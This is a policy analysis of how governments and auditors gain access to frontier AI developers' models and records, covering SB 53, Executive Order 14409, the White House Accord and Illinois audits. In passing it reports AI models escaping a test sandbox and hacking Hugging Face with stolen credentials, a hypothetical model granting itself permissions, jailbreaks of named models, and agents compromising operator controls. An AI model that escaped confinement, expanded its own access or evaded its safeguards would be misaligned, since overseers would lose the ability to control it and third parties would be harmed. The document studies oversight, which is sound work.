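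OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

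The case is fairly good evidence for publication. An outside group compared two public documents and found a possible violation within days, without official help. But the group couldn't determine whether there was one, because that depended on OpenAI's internal test records. The attorney general could have subpoenaed those records and may have done so.

In July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. KQED reported that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

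A model that deceives its developer can also trigger a report under the statute, even if no one is injured. The statute excludes only tests designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. A state lawyer could have argued that the models had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. That argument would have been hard to win, because exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, and the state would also have had to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

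The deadline is also uncertain because, as Mondaq points out, SB 53 doesn't define "discover". Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. If the 15 days start only when a developer makes that connection, a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stronger rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. OpenAI may have mixed motives, but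 a duty to report hacking of third parties would place very little burden on a smaller rival unless its models were doing the hacking.

### What a developer's summary is worth

Critics say developers use summaries to tell a supervisor mainly what they want it to know. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions for enforcement. Reason Foundation, which takes a free-market position, worries in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that quarterly summaries will become a formality that buries the real risks unless OES analyses them and shares what it learns.

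*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as an approach that lets companies design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The people behind the report have a stake in this approach. Its lead writer was also a lead writer of the California Report, and another contributor, who co-led the California Report, has since joined Anthropic. On verification, ARI's account is closer to the statute, which requires officials to receive documents and review incident reports but gives them no new power to examine a developer's records.

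The better defence is that the law makes lying risky. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. An employee who knows that a summary hides a failed test can tell the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

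These protections have some force because SB 53 also fixed a problem that Bommasani and colleagues had identified. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, and breaking a company's own safety policy is often legal. In California, a large developer that breaks its framework now breaks the law, so an employee who reports it is reporting illegal conduct.

The act's own whistleblower protections are narrow, however. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they exclude contractors. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. The maximum fine is also small: $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. And a statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable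 at the time, so a developer could defend an optimistic reading of an uncertain test.

Above all, these rules punish false statements but do little about vague ones. Take the developer from the earlier example, whose testers found in April that its next model could help someone grow a pathogen. Suppose staff were already using the model, and the company included the result in an internal-use assessment. Its summary might say that the model "showed elevated capability in one biological domain and remains subject to appropriate safeguards". That could all be true, so an employee would have no false statement to report. But an OES official would not learn which step the model helped with, how often it succeeded or whether the safeguards had been tested.

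The May incident, in which a model gave itself permissions inside the company, might not reach OES, because it would count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived its developer and the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

The public can at least test a vague framework or system card against other documents, as the Midas Project did. Outsiders can't do that with a confidential summary, so the documents that most need checking are read by the fewest people. The state could improve these summaries with little effort by specifying what they must contain, starting with the tests, the results and any disagreement among the assessors.

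California's government now accepts much of the criticism. In September 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the governor ordered state agencies to recommend ways to verify frameworks independently and extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". In November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agencies recommended that the state set baseline standards, expand incident reporting and require independent testing from training through deployment. Most of this would require legislation. The headline recommendations do not include a register of developers.

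## The case for voluntary access, and the charge that it becomes licensing

SB 53 lets California require a developer to send it a summary of a risk assessment, but gives state officials no right to test the model. Two technical bodies have tested unreleased models since 2024 without such a right, because the developers let them: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK's AI Security Institute.

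Defenders of voluntary access say that it shows officials more, and sooner, than legal demands do. A company's lawyers will answer only what a legal demand asks, whereas a company that wants a second opinion on its model has a reason to show testers where it is weak. Voluntary agreement also gives officials access before most legal duties begin, since the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report are both due around release. And a developer loses little by giving testers bad news if they can't fine anyone or stop a launch. The testers' lack of those powers is the most important condition, and it became doubtful in the summer of 2026.

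OpenAI gave an example of the benefits in September 2025. CAISI's testers had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and had built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A supervisor waiting for answers to a questionnaire would have heard about them much later, if at all. But OpenAI chose to publicize this example, and outsiders don't know how many other findings developers have ignored.

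Voluntary promises have also failed. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. Access improved later in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

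### What developers have agreed to share

Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

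The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings, with staff from other agencies taking part. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions to learn what a model could explain about nerve agents, for example, to someone who got past its refusals. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

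The Next Web describes the agreements as voluntary commitments rather than contracts and reports that a developer can withdraw at any time. NIST's announcement doesn't mention withdrawal, but no statute would prevent it. CAISI can't block a release, issue a subpoena or compel disclosure.

The public terms cover testing in much more detail than documents. NIST mentions "information-sharing" but names no record that a developer must hand over. Some developers have still shared a good deal. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given the American and British testers details of how it built its safeguards, the weaknesses it already knew about, and its internal rules on which requests to refuse. Few supervisors with legal powers are known to have obtained as much. But Anthropic chose what to include, and as far as the public terms show, another developer could withhold the same information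 without breaking its agreement.

The UK institute also relies on voluntary access; British law gives it no power to demand a model or a file. In a July 2025 memorandum with the British government, OpenAI agreed to share technical information with the institute, and that December Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas for joint safety research. These promises cover more than testing, but they are about research, and neither gives the institute a right to a complete technical file or a record of incidents.

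Also, neither body is a supervisor. CAISI sends its findings to the developer and to other federal agencies, so the Californian official who has only a vague summary doesn't receive them.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The White House responded by drafting an executive order on early access to such models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made government review mandatory. A later draft set a review window of 90 days. President Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want to slow innovation, then signed a softer version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

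*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

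The definition contains no test based on training compute or revenue, and the only danger it covers is hacking. The earlier example of a model that could help someone grow a pathogen would fall outside the order if that model was mediocre at hacking.

The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer can use it to ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

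The order sets an access period of up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be weeks before the public gets it. Many press accounts count the 30 days back from public release instead, so the government could see a model earlier than they suggest. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could satisfy the order by giving the NSA access for a single afternoon. The order also gives the government access only to models, and doesn't mention technical files, test results or risk assessments.

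Section 3(c) contains the disclaimer. Nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned early on that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once most of an industry joins, and that a company that stays out may face informal pressure. It also noted that a developer might not know in advance whether its model was covered, because the criteria are classified and the public had no chance to comment on them.

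### What is known of the framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, the White House went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

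The order lists what the framework was supposed to contain, but the public does not know what is actually in it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

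Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK institute depends on the goodwill of mostly American companies. If the framework let developers show a covered model only to partners Washington had approved, British testers could lose early access to the models they most want to see. The UK government did not respond when Axios asked about the arrangements (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

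### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even those living in the United States. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Anthropic found the rule too complex to enforce and shut the models down for everybody.

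The dispute concerned another private company's claim that it had found a jailbreak for Fable, meaning a way to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. According to Cato, the government relied on verbal evidence and cited no expert-led evaluation.

The administration lifted the controls after private talks. Fable returned after several weeks with tighter safeguards, and it switched users to a weaker model more often than before.

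Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and on June 26 it launched the model to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI said it was limiting the launch "at their request". Altman called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release, which followed on July 9. The request had apparently delayed the public launch by 13 days.

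The disclaimer in Section 3(c) didn't prevent any of this. It limits only what Section 3 of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department's export powers come from elsewhere. Another clause expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority. An administration can therefore keep its promise not to create a licence under the order while using a different power to take a model off the market.

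### The charge from left and right

De facto licensing means that developers wait for official approval even though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* applies the term to the events of that summer. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amounted to one, with the president deciding what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public may use it. According to the paper, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

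The Center, which is on the left, mainly fears abuse of power. It points out that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a separate dispute, and that a president could secretly favour one company or political party when choosing trusted partners. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and would let Congress give the executive temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

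The Cato Institute calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than open licensing. Cato dislikes the way the FDA approves drugs and doesn't want the same for AI. But a drug company at least knows the procedure, receives a decision on technical grounds and can challenge it, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato also wants Congress to act, but through a narrower law limited to significant risks.

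The administration has not answered this charge in detail, but the text of the disclaimer supports its position. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, defended the order when Trump signed it. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes him as saying that the framework applies only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and that companies can fit 30 calendar days around their other preparations without delaying a release. His argument was reasonable at the time, but he made it before the export controls and the delay to GPT-5.6.

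An official told Axios that the White House won't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified. That explains why the White House is allowed to keep the framework private, but not why it should.

### Was access voluntary, and were the standards secret?

The critics combine two separate complaints, that companies had no real choice and that nobody could see the rules. A government could publish every standard and still force companies to comply, or it could keep its standards secret in a scheme that companies are free to ignore.

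The evidence on whether developers can refuse testing is mixed. Cato concludes that companies that refuse will probably face retaliation, but the Fable case is a poor example, since Anthropic said it had taken part in testing. The government stopped the company anyway, which calls into question whether a developer may release a model freely, not whether it may decline testing. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review and then released a covered model, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did.

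GPT-5.6 is better evidence of de facto licensing. No law barred a public launch on June 26, yet OpenAI held back until officials were satisfied. Still, two companies in one month don't prove that a permanent system exists. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini reports no delay.

The complaint about secrecy is much stronger, because officials admit the facts. Some of the secrecy is defensible. A developer that knew the NSA's test questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn from a published benchmark which weaknesses worry the government. The EU likewise lets its officials hide their tests from the provider. But these reasons don't justify hiding the length of a review, the confidentiality terms or the rules for choosing a trusted partner, which the White House could publish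 now without revealing any test questions.

Secrecy also helps the companies already involved. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer that hasn't seen the terms can't easily decide whether to accept them.

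For a supervisor who wants documents, the loss of trust may be the worst result. Developers were supposed to speak more freely to testers who had no power over them. Once a bad finding might lead another part of the government to withdraw the product, a cautious lawyer will want to review what the engineers send. The testers could then get answers as guarded as those given under subpoena, with no legal power to demand more.

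### A weaker CAISI

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after another presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

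The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 8 that the centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear political interference with findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The Next Web's figure of nearly 200 staff is hard to believe on that budget, which would leave about $50,000 per person for all expenses, including computers.

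On October 16 the centre also published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents, jointly with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their definition of a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The practices also cover near-misses. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the recommended steps.

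This definition is better than the ones in the statutes because it requires neither deception nor actual harm. It could therefore cover the May episode in the earlier example, when a model gave itself permissions inside the company. But the guidance doesn't require the developer to report the episode, even if the developer agrees that it fits the definition.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments, which Trump called "self-policing".

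Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, engage an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The auditor reports to that committee, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The Accord does not name a government auditor or a common testing method.

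The Accord does not require companies to send audit reports to the government or admit officials, so it gives a supervisor nothing to read. It may still be useful indirectly, because it should cause companies to create new records. A board committee that discusses an audit leaves minutes and a report, and a supervisor with legal powers could ask for both. The FTC might also act against a company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises.

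After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By January 31, 2027, they would have minimum standards for internal controls in place and would aim to have a board committee review compliance. The dates make it easier to check whether a company has done what it said, but the announcement attached no penalty for missing them.

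Side by side, the voluntary arrangements offer officials much more testing than reading:

| Arrangement | Testing by officials | Documents for officials |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Before and after release | "Information-sharing"; no particular record named in public |
| UK AI Security Institute | Often before release | Technical and research information from some developers |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None named in the order; the framework is unpublished |
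| October incident practices | None | Notice of an incident, if the developer follows the advice |
| White House Accord | None | None; auditors report to the company's board |

The Accord acknowledges that its measures might later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. On November 10, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would go further than the Accord and fill some of the empty spaces in the last column. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that before releasing a model, developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

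The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would effectively be licensing, though with a published procedure and a time limit. Anthropic had neither in June.

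## The case for independent auditors who report to the regulator

Under the White House Accord, an outside auditor examines a developer's safety practices and reports to a committee of the developer's own board. Supporters of regulatory audits want the law to require the audit and to require that the findings go to a public supervisor. They argue that a developer's account of its own model proves little until someone qualified has checked it against the underlying records, and that few supervisors employ anyone who could do so. They therefore want qualified outsiders to see everything and the supervisor to read their findings.

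The argument depends on four claims: that developers' documents contain omissions and errors, that readers can't find these problems from the documents alone, that supervisors lack the staff to investigate, and that outside auditors can investigate without becoming dependent on the company. If the last claim is false, the auditors' reports will be unreliable too.

None of this needs a register of developers, because a statute can require every company that meets its definition to hire an auditor, though some versions do need a list of auditors.

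### What developers leave out

Outsiders can rarely compare a safety document with the records behind it, so most of the evidence comes from a few cases in which OpenAI or Anthropic gave them access.

Readers can spot some omissions from the documentation alone. OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models lists the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers as sources of training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, found that the card didn't make clear exactly how OpenAI acquired the data.

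For the inquiry into July's break-in at Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Reuters doesn't suggest that OpenAI held anything back on purpose. But an official who had received the first batch by email, and didn't know what a full set looked like, would probably have taken it for the whole record.

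Reviewers can also improve the reasoning in a document. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of models automating research and development. It later updated its review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update.

Other parts of Anthropic's documentation have held up well. In its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined all five of Anthropic's redactions. It thought that publishing the redacted passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about some of the information in one passage. One passage that Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

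These reviews found missing data and arguments that needed work at two companies, but none caught a developer lying. Both companies had agreed to be reviewed, and no one knows what an auditor would find at a developer that had never agreed.

### What a reader can't check

A careful reader can catch some problems without an auditor, as the Midas Project did when it compared OpenAI's framework with a system card. But a reader can't tell from the documents alone whether a test was sound, or whether the developer actually fixed a fault it exposed.

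The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a single method that generally bypassed the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word. If the institute couldn't confirm the claim, an official in Springfield, Illinois, couldn't do so from a copy of the system card.

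Auditors also have limits. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says that accuracy falls further when evaluators move from a single model to several agents working together. An auditor can therefore say with some confidence that a developer ran the tests it claims to have run and reported them fairly, but with much less confidence that the model is safe. A regulator would be wrong to treat a clean report as a finding that the model is safe.

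### Whether the government should do it instead

Supervisors are short of staff. Even the EU's AI Office would struggle to rerun a developer's tests. Illinois has assigned its new law to its emergency management and homeland security agency.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, draws a different conclusion from the shortage. It wants independent assurance but says that a private market for it doesn't yet exist, so the government should do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private firms it has approved. Even then, ARI wants the government to keep the authority to act when those firms fail.

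The British institute shows that a government willing to pay can build a capable team. But in the United States, ARI's plan would need Congress to create and fund one, while a state can order developers to hire auditors now, as Illinois has done.

### What Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls it the first law in the country to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

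The Illinois General Assembly's text requires that the auditor have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may control how the auditor handles these materials, for instance by banning copies. The act has no provision on running the model, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a test would have to argue that the model counts as "materials".

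The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the main duties, and must describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, name the people who did the audit, and disclose their conflicts of interest, their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

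The developer receives this report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general. Both can also request access to the report, but only with redactions, so the state gets no more of it than the public does. The permitted grounds for redaction are broad: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws.

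The audit covers more than its title suggests, because the same section also requires the company to follow its safety framework and send the state summaries of internal-use risk, and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor can therefore compare a quarterly summary with the full assessment behind it, which no Illinois official has an express right to do. The duty to report incidents is in a different section and falls outside the audit, although the framework, which is audited, must cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

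If the April pathogen result and the May incident from the earlier example happened in 2028, an auditor could read the developer's full pathogen assessment and see how much its vague summary to the state left out. But the act requires only a summary and sets no level of detail, so the auditor might well find that the company had complied. The audit would be more useful for the May incident, in which a model gave itself permissions. The company's framework must explain how it handles models that get round its oversight, and the auditor could check whether staff had followed the framework. The state might read about either event many months later, if the passage was not redacted.

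Illinois also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had such standards for generations, but standards for auditing frontier AI barely exist. The first few auditors will largely write their own.

A developer that fails to hire an auditor faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. The state keeps a list of developers through the annual disclosure statement, but it doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

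### California registers the auditors

California keeps no list of frontier developers, but on September 9, 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on their auditors. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

The other law, SB 813, sets up a higher grade of auditor, the "independent verification organization". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors apply for this status, what they must show, and when they can lose it. Grounds for losing it will include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity. A designated auditor may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must not depend on the company operationally or for management.

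Hiring one of these auditors is expressly voluntary under SB 813. A developer has some reason to hire one, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may consider an audit that met the state's standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case. The contract between the developer and the auditor determines what the auditor may see.

Under SB 813, each designated auditor must report every year to the agency and the legislature, and may redact what it sends. But the report covers the auditor's own methods, funding and governance, and need not include anything about a developer's model. The law as it stands therefore gives officials no access to developers' risk assessments. It will be much more useful if the legislature follows the state agencies' November recommendation to require independent testing, since California would then already have a way to decide who is qualified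 to do it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require outside review and registration of the reviewers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill builds on a framework the company published in June. That framework left out any developer whose models fell below a high size threshold. It also left out developers with neither annual AI revenue above $500 million nor an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The spending test would cover some companies that California does not, such as a well-funded laboratory with no product.

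Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Of the designs discussed here, only this one requires the evaluator to warn the government directly, without waiting for the developer to edit a report. Baker Botts mentions no duty to send the department the evaluator's other findings. The public would get the developers' safety plans and their reports on new models.

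The word "imminent" could exclude a lot. A model that helps with one step in growing a pathogen may be dangerous without posing an imminent risk if no customer can use it yet. The permissions incident would be even harder to classify as an imminent risk.

The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it displaced the Illinois audit, the state would lose even its redacted report. Baker Botts stresses that this is an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. The draft also comes from a company that it would regulate and that already has evaluators in its offices.

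### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that these evaluators can watch a model develop during training, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first partner, and acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

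The gap soon led to an argument over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared losing trade secrets and that evaluators might take what they learned to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at a second at the same time.

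Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it only redacted confidential information and did not ask to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Since the developer usually decides what is confidential, both companies' assurances can be true even under a contract like that one.

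More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter from evaluators that sets out minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic's terms with METR, announced on October 15, meet a good part of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted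 content. Newer partners have more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will have six people in the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mostly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

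Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the outside team and chooses which staff the team may speak to. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and thinks well of the evaluators, but says the terms fall far short of what Altman promised. He notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which the Illinois audit will examine.

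Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. Employees may also be wary of talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

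No supervisor is party to any of these agreements, and their published terms don't require an evaluator to tell one anything. The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the outsider may see | What the government receives | What the public receives | Official list of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | All "reasonably necessary" materials | The redacted report | A summary and the redacted report | No |
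| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever the contract allows | Under SB 813, the auditor's report on its own methods and funding | No audit findings under SB 813 | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The developer and its models, in regular reviews | Warning of an imminent listed risk within 72 hours | The developer's safety plan and model reports | Yes |
| Anthropic's terms with METR | Roughly what its internal risk teams see | Nothing required | METR's assessments, with redactions | No |
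| OpenAI's November agreements | Agreed models, records and staff | Nothing required | Some findings, with redactions | No |

### How much access is enough

Developers and auditors argue mostly about how much of a model's inner workings an outsider should be able to see. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether that is the right focus. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model the auditor could observe, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's answer. At higher levels it also received the model's confidence, and then the hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations that lead to the answer.

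For one task, Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 simple models, and the auditor had to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people. Asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while seeing further into the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in the model's answers.

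In another task, the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the auditor saw only the answers, it scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Its score rose as it gained access to the model's confidence and then to some of the hidden layers.

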